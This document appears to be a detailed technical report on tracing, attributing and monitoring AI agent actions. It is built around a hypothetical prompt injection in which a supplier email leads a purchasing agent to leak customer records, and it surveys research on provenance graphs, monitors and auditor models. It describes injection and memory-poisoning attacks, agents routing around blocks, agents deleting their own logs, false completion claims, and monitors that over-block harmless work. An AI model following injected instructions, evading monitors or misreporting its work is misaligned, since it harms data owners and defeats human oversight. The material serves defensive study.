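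Microsoft also offers to flag agents that behave suspiciously, and LevelBlue recommends blocking any agent rated high-risk. When Datadog Security Labs checked in July, Microsoft's documentation listed all risk detections for agents as offline, so a blocking rule based on them would have had nothing to act on.

Tuesday's upload would be missing for a simpler reason. The job runner isn't an agent, so if it logged in through Entra, its sign-in would correctly carry the label "Not Agentic". An analyst who filtered for agents would miss the only step that took data out of the company.

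### The approach at the IETF and NIST

Microsoft's scheme works best for agents that a company registers with Microsoft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide one that works across vendors. The group includes people from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and the identity company Okta, and it builds on existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. According to SecureW2's summary of the March version, *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the draft treats an agent as a workload, like any other running program. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and proves it with a cryptographic credential. The draft calls fixed API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, "an antipattern for agent identity".

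In practice, the two differ in who can check an agent's identity. A Microsoft agent identity is an entry in one company's directory, and the agent depends on its blueprint for tokens. Under the IETF proposal, another organisation that trusted the issuer could in principle verify the agent's credential without using the same directory. That would help the freight firm identify the agent, but the firm would still need a delegation record to learn about Keller.

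SecureW2's headline overstates the draft's authority. In March the draft was a proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, and the IETF hadn't told anyone to do anything. An IETF working group has since adopted it, and by September it had a successor under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, which may still change a great deal.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), came out in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE invites more on a rolling basis.

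### Does a unique identity solve attribution?

Suppose the purchasing agent at Keller's employer has its own identity and uses delegated tokens everywhere, and each system logs both the agent's name and Keller's. Monday's records then consistently show that purchasing-agent-03, acting for M. Keller, read a message, looked up 400 customers, saved a file and committed a job.

With this record, the analyst no longer has to work out whether two accounts belong to one agent, and can disable purchasing-agent-03 while everyone else keeps working. But the record also attaches Keller's name to a scheduled job that she never requested and may not know exists. A delegated token shows that she let the agent act for her, not that she wanted this particular action, and someone reading the log in a hurry could blame her with more confidence than before.

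The token's scope, `customers.read`, doesn't show whether the query was part of the task either, because it covers reading one customer or 400. Goli wants an agent's authority to match its current task, and a token limited to customers with open orders from this supplier might have blocked most of the query. But someone would have to turn "summarise this supplier" into that limit before the agent started, and do the same for every other request.

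Goli also recommends that a policy system outside the model record each decision to allow an action, along with the policy version, the facts it considered and any human approval. TinyFish notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions have no attribute for such a decision, so companies must add their own. For Monday's query, the record would probably show that the database allowed it because purchasing staff may read customer records, but it would not show why the agent made the query.

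In Microsoft's scenario, a research agent passes hidden instructions to an email agent. Identity records have the same limit here, even though there is no confusion over accounts. If both agents had unique identities and flawless delegation records, the log would correctly show that the email agent sent sensitive documents on its user's behalf, but the identity records would not contain the instructions that caused it to do so.

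## What caused an action, and whether the record can be trusted

With good identity records, an analyst knows that purchasing-agent-03 looked up 400 customers on Keller's behalf. To explain why, the analyst has to connect the query to something the agent had read. The supplier's email is the obvious candidate because it appears in Monday's trace 27 seconds before the query. But the agent had also received its standing instructions and Keller's request before the query, so the order of events doesn't establish that the email caused it.

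### Earlier, influential or justifying

A list of steps in order of time doesn't separate three relations between the email and the query:

- The email came before the query. The timestamps settle this.
- The email influenced the query if, without it, the agent would have made a different query or none.
- The email justified the query if it gave the agent good grounds for it. It didn't, because a supplier has no authority over the company's customer records.

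*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do, and distinguishes execution provenance from evidence tracing. It defines execution provenance as a typed graph of a run, which records what the agent read, produced and did, and how these are related. Evidence tracing keeps only what supports, contradicts or supplies the content of a claim or action. Two very different runs can look identical in this narrower view, so an investigator can't reconstruct a run from it.

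In the survey, each step has a timestamp, but no edge joins two steps merely because one followed the other.

Security teams should look for inputs that influence an action without justifying it. The survey's example is a poisoned item in an agent's memory that causes an action but provides no support for it. The supplier's email is another example.

### A graph that leads back to the email

A provenance graph links data and actions with edges that show what came from, used or influenced what. Much of the work on AI agents borrows from PROV, a standard that the W3C published in 2013. PROV has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file or an email. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a query. An agent is anyone or anything that bears responsibility, so Keller and her software are both agents in PROV's sense. PROV's edges point from a result to what it came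 from, which suits an investigator who starts with the damage and works backwards.

PROV was designed for data in general and has no relation for evidence that supports a claim. Wang and colleagues extend it to nine relations in four families:

| Family | Relations | How someone establishes them | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | Software usually records them as they happen | The upload used `jobs/sync.yml` |
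| Derivation | Derive | By checking whether one content is a transformation of the other | `summary.csv` came from the customer records |
| Causal | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually by rerunning the agent with something changed | The email triggered the customer query |
| Semantic | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | By reading both contents and judging them | Keller's request doesn't support the query |

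With these relations, the upload leads back to the email along two paths:

```
upload, Tuesday 04:30 UTC
|-- used --> summary.csv                                  recorded
|   `-- derived from --> 400 customer records             compared
|       `-- generated by --> customer query               recorded
|           `-- triggered by --> message 7f31             INFERRED
|
`-- used --> jobs/sync.yml                                recorded
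    `-- generated by --> commit                           recorded
        `-- triggered by --> message 7f31                 INFERRED
```

The drawing requires better logs than the company had. The runner would have to record which files it opened, and someone would have to keep both the query result and the file so an analyst could compare them. Even then, no system would have recorded the last edge of either path.

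Wang and colleagues therefore label each edge with its origin. The software that runs the agent records some edges as events happen, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent reports others about itself. Self-reported edges are the weakest evidence. They include a model's written reasoning, which is text the model produced and not an observation of the computation behind the action. That reasoning may mention factors that didn't affect the action or omit ones that did.

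Finer logs, even ones that record every word the model produces, don't yield an influence edge. In their survey, Wang and colleagues therefore advise companies that want to explain their agents' actions to keep recording at the level of steps and spend the money on the ability to replay runs.

### Did the email cause the query?

The model receives its instructions, Keller's request and the email in one prompt, so an ordinary log can't show which passage caused the action. The company could test the hidden paragraph's effect by replaying Monday's run with harmless copies of the tools and having the mail tool return message 7f31 with that paragraph removed.

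If the agent asks for all 400 customers in 18 of 20 replays with the paragraph and in none of 20 without it, that is strong evidence that the paragraph caused the query. A single replay of each kind would be weak evidence, since agents vary from run to run. The company also needs the same model, which the vendor may have withdrawn, and at least one replay for every suspected link. Even a careful test can mislead if two passages in the email each asked for the customer list, because removing only one would change nothing and neither would appear to be a cause.

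Nobody will do this for every action, let alone while the agent is working. The cautious alternative is to link each output to everything that was in the prompt. Every prompt contains the results of all earlier tool calls, so for a run with *n* calls the number of links between them is

```
links = n(n - 1) / 2
```

Monday's four calls give six links, which an analyst can check by hand, but a run of 200 calls gives 19,900. An outside email near the start of such a run is linked to every later action, including the harmless ones. A rule that blocked every action influenced by outside text would stop Keller's agent from summarising the supplier's emails. If the agent saves a note for later use, the links continue into next week's runs. AgentLoupe's labels avoid some of this build-up because they reset with each new request, but they don't separate the influences within one prompt.

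*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) shows what a graph can and can't establish from logs alone. The paper measures the distance between an untrusted text and a later sensitive action in two ways. Sequence distance is the number of steps between them. Influence distance is the length of the shortest path between them in a graph with added edges for recorded connections, such as one between saving a note and reading it again. If an agent writes a note at step 6 and reads it at step 24, the two steps are 18 apart in the sequence but only one edge apart in the graph.

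Across 454 pairs from 360 test runs, the median sequence distance was 23 and the median influence distance was 12. The graph had a shorter path for 96.9% of pairs, partly because of a generous rule that linked each tool call to its own result, although the two are arguably one event. Without those links, 91.0% of pairs still had a shorter path, but the median reduction fell from nine steps to three. In shorter banking tasks with no saved notes, only 33.8% of pairs had a shorter path.

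Hossain and Haldar emphasise that a short path shows only possible influence. All but 14 of their 454 pairs had a shortcut, so at least 75 of the 89 pairs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one, yet none of the attacks on that model succeeded. For the two OpenAI models, which often obeyed the injected text, the size of the saving didn't reliably predict which attacks would work.

The distances may be more useful as an alarm that takes little compute. A rule that blocked sensitive actions within two or three edges of untrusted text stopped five attack actions that the same rule missed when it counted steps instead of edges. It did so without blocking any more harmless actions, but with only five cases the improvement could be chance.

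### Tracing each argument to its source

Tracing each argument of a tool call separately can reduce false links. In a payment, for instance, the amount may come from the user and the account number from an email. A graph that links the whole call to both sources doesn't show which source supplied which argument.

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, build such a graph and use it to decide whether a tool call may go ahead. Their software adds fields to each tool's form, in which the agent must report where every argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. It removes these fields before the tool runs. For Monday's commit, the report might look like this:

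```
ARGUMENT   VALUE                             SOURCE         TYPE
path       jobs/sync.yml                     none           generated
content    ...files.outside.example...       read_message   derived
```

These are self-reports, so a hijacked agent could falsely name Keller's request as the source of a value it found in the email. Agent-Sentry therefore searches earlier untrusted results for the exact value. It also checks where the call falls in the sequence, which tools came before it and how many sensitive arguments have a trusted source. A conventional machine-learning classifier uses 17 such features to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows calls below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above.

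If the classifier doesn't settle a call, the software checks a list of argument values from earlier harmless runs. If that doesn't settle it either, a language model compares the call with the user's request. In the main test, the classifier settled 96.1% of decisions by itself, and only 3.1% went to the language model.

Sequeira and colleagues tested this on 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 runs in which a prompt injection had succeeded, with agents for banking, shopping, travel and other work. Across seven agents, the system allowed an average of 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked an average of 96.8% of attacks. On a smaller set of runs from existing benchmarks, it allowed about 95% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks.

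These are good results for a system that rarely needs a second model, but stopping about one harmless run in 28 would annoy people who use an agent all day. The results also come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't cover what happens if a live agent responds to a block by trying something else. The weakest results were for the GitHub and shopping agents, whose legitimate work often depends on values from strangers, such as the text of a bug report.

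Agent-Sentry checks only tools that change something, so it would have let the customer query through and checked the new file first. It would have had a reasonable chance of stopping the commit, since purchasing runs don't normally end in a code repository. The search for copied values might not have helped, because if the agent wrote the job file itself and took only the address from the email, the full argument wouldn't appear in the email's text.

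The paper goes too far in claiming that an injected action always has at least one argument value that came from an untrusted source. An email could persuade an agent to delete a file that Keller had named in her own request, and the file name would then have come from a trusted source. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can't reliably catch a false account number in an otherwise ordinary invoice.

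*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an agent's run as if it were a computer program, rather than asking the agent where the values it used came from. It builds one graph for the order of execution, another for the movement of data, and a third that combines the two. A registry adds security information about each tool and piece of data. AgentArmor then assigns security types to the nodes and checks, for example, that confidential data doesn't reach somewhere it shouldn't.

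AgentArmor uses an analyser to infer the edges in its graphs that are hard to determine, those from earlier text to a new action. Sequeira and colleagues point out that the additional language model it uses to build the graphs also reads untrusted content. An attacker's text could therefore mislead the model that is meant to trace that text's influence. On AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, AgentArmor reduced the success rate of attacks to 3%, while the agents' usefulness fell by about 1%.

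### Searching for a path, or for an unusual one

Investigators may care more about tracing a bad outcome to its origin than about blocking a call. Li and colleagues designed Agent-BOM for this kind of tracing. It is named after the bill of materials, the list of components that software companies keep for their products. Agent-BOM's graph has a stable layer for what the agent has available, such as its model, tools and long-term memory. A second layer holds what happens during a run, from the goal and context to the reasoning, decision and action. Edges between the layers record, for instance, that an action invoked a tool or wrote to memory. Nodes and edges also have security attributes, such as how far to trust a source and whether the user confirmed an action.

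An audit rule in Agent-BOM has four parts, which could apply to Monday's run like this:

1. Entry: start at the commit, because a supplier summary doesn't call for one.
2. Backward tracing: follow the edges through the agent's decision, reasoning and context to message 7f31, which came from an outsider.
3. Forward tracing: follow the edges from the commit to the new scheduled job.
4. Conditions: report a violation if the source is untrusted, the action exceeds the request and something outside the agent has changed.

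Forward tracing would end at the job file unless someone also added the runner's records to the graph. The backward path is also less reliable than it appears, because part of it passes through the model's reasoning, which would count as a self-report under the survey's classification.

Li and colleagues built the graph from live runs of OpenClaw, a software framework for agents, with GPT-5 as the model. They reproduced four kinds of attack. In one, a destructive instruction stored in the agent's memory during one session led it to delete a folder in a later session. Agent-BOM linked the two sessions, the memory and the deletion. It also reconstructed the other three attacks, but the researchers already knew what had happened and had written rules for those risks. They report no error rates, so the study doesn't show how often the rules would flag a harmless run.

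*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns what an agent normally does and flags departures from it, almost entirely avoiding the question of what influenced the agent. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a company can collect at a gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. From past runs, it works out which tools come before others and which can run in either order. It also summarises how the contents of the calls should fit together. In the paper's clinic example, a patient with a sore foot shouldn't be sent to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the tools ran in a familiar order.

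The two test scenarios are healthcare and corporate procurement, and the second is close to the purchasing agent's work. Each has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. TraceAegis scored 0.96 for procurement and 0.93 for healthcare on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. If the test included all 300 abnormal procurement runs, one way to score 0.96 would be to miss 12 of them and raise 12 false alarms.

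A commit after a new file would probably break the order of actions TraceAegis had learned for a purchasing agent, so TraceAegis could have flagged Monday's run without any influence edges. But it couldn't have identified the email as the cause. It also needs learning data free of harmful runs. By design, new runs can add relationships to its model of normal behaviour but can't remove old ones, so a harmful run in the learning data would continue to count as normal.

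Each of these systems covers part of what an investigator needs. In their survey, Wang and colleagues find the same across the field and identify three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as blocking, auditing and recovery. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence and tool results to memory, outside effects and repair. Records protected against later changes are rarely reported.

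They found the 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no independent second reader checked their ratings, so another team might have found exceptions. The third gap is the most serious for an investigation, because a graph drawn from an altered log can be convincing but wrong.

### Is anything missing, and has anyone changed it?

A record is complete if it contains everything that happened. No agreed measure of completeness exists for agent traces, because the missing part is unrecorded. The survey suggests testing a logging system against a reference setup that records everything. In daily use, a company can compare records from different sources. If the database has logged two queries by purchasing-agent-03 on Monday and the agent's trace contains only one, the trace is incomplete. Numbering the entries makes a lost entry detectable, since the sequence would jump from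 17 to 19, for example, but it doesn't reveal actions that never received a number.

Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. It should be out of the agent's reach, as in AgentTrace, because an agent that can edit its own log can delete the record of its mistakes, whether or not anyone told it to. The storage administrator may still be able to change old entries, and any false entries are preserved too.

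*PACE* (2026) presents a system that controls tool calls and keeps an append-only record so that its decisions can be checked. When an agent proposes a call, the software freezes a copy of every argument, so later checks can't read a value the agent has since changed. It then looks up the origin of each argument. A verifier can later repeat the decision from the record without running the agent again. This confirms whether the software decided correctly on the facts it had recorded, but those facts could be wrong or incomplete.

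A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and even a tiny change in the data gives a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the entry and the fingerprint before it:

```
hash(i) = H( hash(i-1), entry(i) )
```

Here are three entries from Monday, with invented four-digit hashes in place of the usual 64 digits:

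```
     ENTRY                                    PREVIOUS   HASH
1    14:02:11  read_message  7f31             0000       9c2e
2    14:02:38  query_customers  rows=400      9c2e       41b7
3    14:03:05  create_file  summary.csv       41b7       e05d
```

If someone later changes `rows=400` to `rows=4`, the hash of entry 2 changes, say to 77d0. Entry 3 still refers to 41b7, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice the mismatch.

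Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash after the change, so the company has to frequently copy the latest hash, e05d, to somewhere that person can't reach. The copy also shows when entries have been removed from the end of the log. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in 41b7 instead of e05d.

A hash chain protects an entry once software has written it, but it doesn't show that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If the database tool had reported four rows when it returned 400, the chain would have preserved the wrong number. If the agent's software had never logged the customer query, `create_file` would have become entry 2, and every hash would still have matched.

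Attestation is a way to check whether a record came from the software that supposedly produced it. A trusted component, often a chip with its own secret key, signs a statement that identifies the software that was running. This matters most when the reader of a log doesn't trust its owner, as when Keller's employer has to convince a customer that it has handed over the genuine record. But the chip would sign the same kind of statement for a program with a logging fault. Wang and colleagues point out that an attested trace can also contain an incorrect inferred edge, such as a false claim that a piece of evidence supports an action.

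According to the survey, the published descriptions of current agent-tracing systems don't establish that the systems have any of these protections. Agent-BOM assumes that nobody can tamper with the collection and storage of its data. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but it is a large assumption to make if the data will be used as evidence in a dispute.

### Prompts that explain everything and expose everyone

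Keller's request and the text of message 7f31 explain Monday's run, which is a strong reason to keep full prompts and tool results. But the same text contains 400 people's records. Logs of other runs might include passwords or access tokens that a tool returned, and anyone who can read the logs could then use them.

Storage also grows quickly, because the agent's software sends the accumulated prompt to the model again after every tool call. If each of 200 calls adds 5 kilobytes, the last prompt is about 1 megabyte, but all 200 prompts together take up about 100 megabytes. Software can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash.

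The same arrangement helps with privacy. The company can keep the hash chain for years and store the text separately, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. After the text is deleted, the chain still shows that the entry existed and that nobody has changed the rest. The software should mix a secret random value into each hash. Otherwise, someone could guess a short item, such as a customer number, and test the guess against the hash. An auditor can't examine deleted text, and Wang and colleagues see no settled answer to this conflict between storing less data and preserving evidence.

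Srikumar and Nguyen think companies should choose what to monitor according to risk, rather than according to engineering budgets as they do now. They argue that an agent that checks loan applications deserves far closer attention than one that summarises meeting notes. They also want a shared format for agent traces that includes privacy rules from the start, covering what goes into the log, who can read it and how long it stays there.

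A sensible compromise for Keller's agent would be to log her request, the email and the arguments of every tool call in full. From the query's results, the log could keep only the number of rows, the field names and the customer numbers. An analyst could still reconstruct Monday's events, and the company would know whom to warn. Automatic filters should remove passwords and tokens before anything reaches the log, though they will miss some that don't look like passwords.

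### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, throughout the system's lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period.

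These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

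An agent that summarises suppliers is probably not high-risk, so Keller's employer would have no logging duty under these articles. It would have one if it used the same agent to rank job applicants. Even then, the articles don't require a company to use hash chains or store complete prompts, and it could satisfy the six-month rule with logs that its own administrators can edit. EU data protection law applies in either case, so an employer that keeps 400 customer records in its agent's logs needs a lawful reason to hold them for as long as it does.

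## Judging a chain while it is running

Suppose Keller's employer has joined its traces, given the purchasing agent its own identity and kept the text of message 7f31 in a protected log. Something still has to decide, at 14:04:20 on Monday, whether the agent may commit a scheduled job. Monitoring software makes such decisions in four main ways:

| Method | What it compares | In the purchasing case | Main weakness |
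|---|---|---|---|
| Single-event rule | One action with a fixed condition | Blocks any commit by the purchasing agent | Ignores everything before the action |
| Sequence rule | An action with earlier actions | Holds a commit that follows a large customer query | Misses other routes to the same result |
| Behavioural baseline | A run with the agent's past runs | Flags the agent's first commit | Flags legitimate new work too |
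| Auditor model | The trace with the request | Finds no reason for a commit in a supplier summary | Costs more, and makes errors that are hard to predict |

The single-event rule needs the fewest resources and would have been enough on Monday. But the company can't ban customer queries or new files in the same way, because purchasing needs both every day.

### A sequence rule and a run it misses

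A sequence rule for the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
when the agent requests action e in run r:
    if   e is a commit or an upload
    and  r contains an earlier customer query q with more than 50 rows
    and  r contains a new file f, saved after q
    then hold e and alert an analyst
```

On Monday the rule would hold the commit because the agent had already queried 400 customers and saved a file. Without the scheduled job, nothing would upload that file.

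*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), which presents algorithms for checking rules about order in time, distinguishes a monitor from a log auditor. A monitor *f* gives a verdict after each new step. A log auditor *f'* takes a stored run of steps *p* and returns the verdict for every point in it:

```
f'(p1, p2, ..., pn) = ( f(p1),  f(p1, p2),  ...,  f(p1, p2, ..., pn) )
```

For Monday's four steps, the rule above gives (fine, fine, fine, violation). Any monitor can work as a log auditor in this way, so the company could run a new rule over last month's logs and count the false alarms before switching it on. Not every log auditor can work as a monitor, because some need the finished run to reach a verdict.

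Now suppose the agent ends its run after saving the file, and commits the job an hour later when Keller asks a follow-up question:

```
RUN A   14:02   query_customers (400 rows), create_file    no alert
RUN B   15:10   commit_file                                no alert
```

The leak is the same, but neither run satisfies all three conditions. The company could make the rule search the agent's past week of activity instead of a single run. This would be harmless for the purchasing agent, since it shouldn't be committing anything. But the wider rule would fire constantly for a coding agent that often looks up customers while fixing bugs.

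### Departure from usual behaviour

TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry both learn from an agent's past runs, so nobody has to think of the dangerous sequence in advance. How well this works depends on how much of the agent's legitimate work those runs cover. When Sequeira and colleagues tested versions of Agent-Sentry on runs it hadn't learned from, those versions allowed 89% to 97% of harmless runs and blocked 95% to 97% of attacks. A rule-based version learned from every run in the benchmark and was then tested on the same runs. It allowed 99.8% of the harmless ones and blocked 94.4% of attacks.

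The 99.8% is a best case that a real company won't reach, because people keep giving agents new work. The first time Keller's agent legitimately uses a new supplier portal, its behaviour will differ from the baseline as clearly as Monday's commit did. A new model version can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. The agent also needs its own identity, or its history will be mixed with Keller's.

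### Asking another model

An auditor model can compare a run directly with what the user asked for, while the other methods need someone to turn the request into rules first. But models vary widely in how well they do this. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models on 3,010 samples, arranged in pairs of one harmful and one harmless response to the same task. The share of harmful responses that a model missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of -0.54 between the two error rates.

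The samples came from question answering, coding and reasoning, so the rates don't carry over to chains across a mailbox, a database and a repository, but a finding about training probably does. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the trained model missed 86% of the coding responses that exploited a loophole in the test. A company that trains an auditor on its past incidents could similarly make it very good at recognising those incidents but worse at detecting other problems.

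The information an auditor receives matters as much as which model it is. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that holds sensitive operations on a computer until a rule, a stored earlier verdict or an auditor model clears them. The auditor receives the task and an operating-system record of what the agent's programs are doing. Across 60 attack scenarios and four models, the system defended successfully in 79.6% of cases on average, ranging from 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without the operating-system record, the same design succeeded in only 29.2%. All four models are now old, but the comparison holds the models constant, so it is good evidence that an auditor needs to see the effects of an agent's actions as well as its tool calls.

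The AgentSentinel paper appears to swap the definitions of false positives and false negatives. Its discussion suggests that AgentSentinel blocked something harmless, often a software installation, in 10.8% of tasks and let something harmful through in 4.2%. Every task contained an attack, so the 10.8% figure doesn't show how often AgentSentinel would interrupt ordinary work.

An auditor also reads text that an attacker may have written. Hu and colleagues ran 20 tests in which hostile material targeted AgentSentinel's own components, and AgentSentinel withstood 17 of them.

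### A rule gate in front of the auditor

Auditing every action with a model is expensive. In a study this October, Zhang and colleagues, at Purdue University, tested whether cheap rules could choose which actions the model reads. Their system works like this:

1. The agent requests an action.
2. A gate checks the action against single-event and sequence rules. One kind of sequence rule looks for sensitive data entering the agent's context, followed by an attempt to send data out.
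3. If a rule fires, the action waits while an auditor model reads the task, the recent trace and a description of the rule.
4. The auditor returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, with an explanation that cites records in the trace.
5. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run. The system then blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

To save space, the system shortens ordinary tool output before the auditor sees it. On Monday this could have removed the hidden instruction from the supplier's email, but the auditor would still have seen that a supplier summary led to a commit.

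Nobody wrote the final rules by hand. The researchers started with one rule, which sent every action that could change something or send information out to the auditor, and a generic audit prompt. A second model then read examples of missed and wrongly flagged runs and proposed new rules and a new prompt. The system kept a proposal only if it raised this score:

```
J = TPR - FPR - λ · C/C0
```

TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of harmful runs flagged, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs flagged. *C* is the average number of tokens (the units of text that models process) that auditing uses per run, and *C0* is the same figure for the starting rule. The researchers set λ to 0.1, so cutting the token use in half was worth as much as five percentage points of detection. Over five rounds of tuning on 80 runs, *J* rose from 0.325 to 0.829:

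```
start:    0.475 - 0.050 - 0.1 × (34.3 / 34.3) = 0.325
round 5:  0.950 - 0.075 - 0.1 × (15.7 / 34.3) = 0.829
```

The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of office tasks in which an agent uses a command line, files, a browser and a chat with simulated colleagues, some of whom press it to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues checked the tuned gate on 74 validation runs, and then on 149 test runs (81 unsafe) from tasks that had played no part in the tuning. The counts in this table follow from their percentages:

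| Runs | Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Audit every action | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47.8k |
| Test | Untuned gate | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34.0k |
| Test | Tuned gate | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14.6k |
| Validation | Untuned gate | 13 of 41 (31.7%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) | 4.38 | 17.7k |
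| Validation | Tuned gate | 32 of 41 (78.0%) | 8 of 33 (24.2%) | 2.28 | 13.2k |

On the test runs, the tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing and raised half as many false alarms, but flagged seven fewer harmful runs. The untuned gate did badly even though it sent most actions to the auditor, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the better audit prompt.

Full auditing caught ten harmful runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate didn't pass the decisive action to the auditor. Those actions were the two browser clicks with no button text, a software upgrade, a call made through Python and a final report. In the other five, the auditor read the right actions but judged them too mildly. Both methods missed another 12 harmful runs, so better gate rules wouldn't have caught those.

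### How far to trust 5.9%

The tuned gate's false-positive rate was 5.9% on the test runs and 24.2% on the validation runs. The gap is surprising because 32 of the 51 validation tasks had also appeared in the tuning runs (with different agents), which should have made them easier. The main cause was the rule that flags a run after three suspicious verdicts. It produced five of the eight false alarms and only two detections on the validation runs, compared with one false alarm and eight detections on the test runs.

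The sample is also small. With only 68 harmless test runs, a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 14% would fit the result. The two sets together had 12 false alarms in 101 harmless runs, or about 12%, which is a better starting point for a company planning its staffing.

The detection rate may be inflated. The auditor model provider's safety filters sometimes blocked a trace because it contained harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each blocked trace as a detection. The filters blocked 15 of the tuned gate's 347 requests, and 14 of its 59 detections were counted only for this reason. Without those 14, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

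Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible, since 14 of the 15 runs that drew one were harmful. But a refusal comes with no explanation, so the analyst has to read the trace without help. The filters can also react to wording. One refused task asked for screenshots taken "silently", and rewriting the audit instructions in neutral terms made no difference. A security department whose own agents handle malicious code all day would probably see many refusals.

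As with Agent-Sentry, the tests replayed recorded runs, so they don't show how a live agent would react to a block. The runs came from older models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel on live agents, which reacted to blocks in different ways. One agent was blocked from installing a program that reads PDF files, tried to build it from source code, was blocked again and gave up on a harmless task. Another, blocked from a risky bulk deletion, deleted the folders one at a time, which was safer.

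Zhang and colleagues also left out every run where their two sources of labels disagreed, and every run where the agent attempted something harmful but didn't complete it. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes ambiguous cases that an auditor would see in practice.

The evaluation also included two simulations with several agents. In one, an outside agent tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent presented a destructive command as routine maintenance. The gated auditor flagged all 20 attack runs and none of the 20 harmless ones, and used over 80% fewer tokens than full auditing. The result on harmless runs is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers still want to add harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

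### One real alert in 80

More than half of the test runs were harmful, so 59 of the tuned gate's 63 flags were correct. In a company, almost every run is harmless. As an illustration, suppose a company has 100,000 runs a day, 100 of them harmful, and the tuned gate performs exactly as it did on the test runs:

```
real alerts    100 × 0.728       =     73
false alarms   99,900 × 0.059    ≈  5,900
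share real     73 / (73 + 5,900) ≈  1.2%, or roughly 1 in 80
```

Full auditing would catch about 82 of the 100 harmful runs but raise nearly 11,800 false alarms, so one alert in 146 would be real. With the tuned gate's rates from the validation runs, about one in 310 would be.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in *J*, which gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false positives. In this company, raising both by one point would catch one more harmful run a day and add 999 false alarms. A company that tunes its own gate should give false positives far more weight.

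*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways of spotting agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. A small conventional classifier flagged a tenth of all runs and found 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the other runs, which is close to the tuned gate's rate. Its flags were right far more often than one time in 80 because about 7% of the runs contained a false claim, whereas only 0.1% of runs in the illustration were harmful.

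The tuned gate could wrongly flag only about one in 1,370 harmless runs if half of its alerts are to be real. Researchers would need more than 4,000 harmless runs with no false alarms to demonstrate a rate that low.

The illustration may be too pessimistic about false alarms. Many OpenAgentSafety tasks pressure the agent to misbehave, so even the harmless runs contain suspicious material, whereas most of what Keller's agent does in a week would never trigger the gate. False alarms also repeat, so an analyst who has seen the same harmless export ten times can write an exception for it.

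### Before the action or alongside it

A blocking monitor makes the agent wait for a verdict, while a parallel monitor lets the action proceed and raises an alert afterwards, as AgentSight's second model does. The choice depends partly on speed. *SentinelAgent* (2026), which is unrelated to AgentSentinel, checks each step against the authority the agent received. Half of its checks took less than 1.86 milliseconds and 95% took less than 3.05 milliseconds, so an agent could wait for every one. In a test of 28 steps, it caught all five attacks and blocked nothing harmless, but the test was too small to show much about its error rates.

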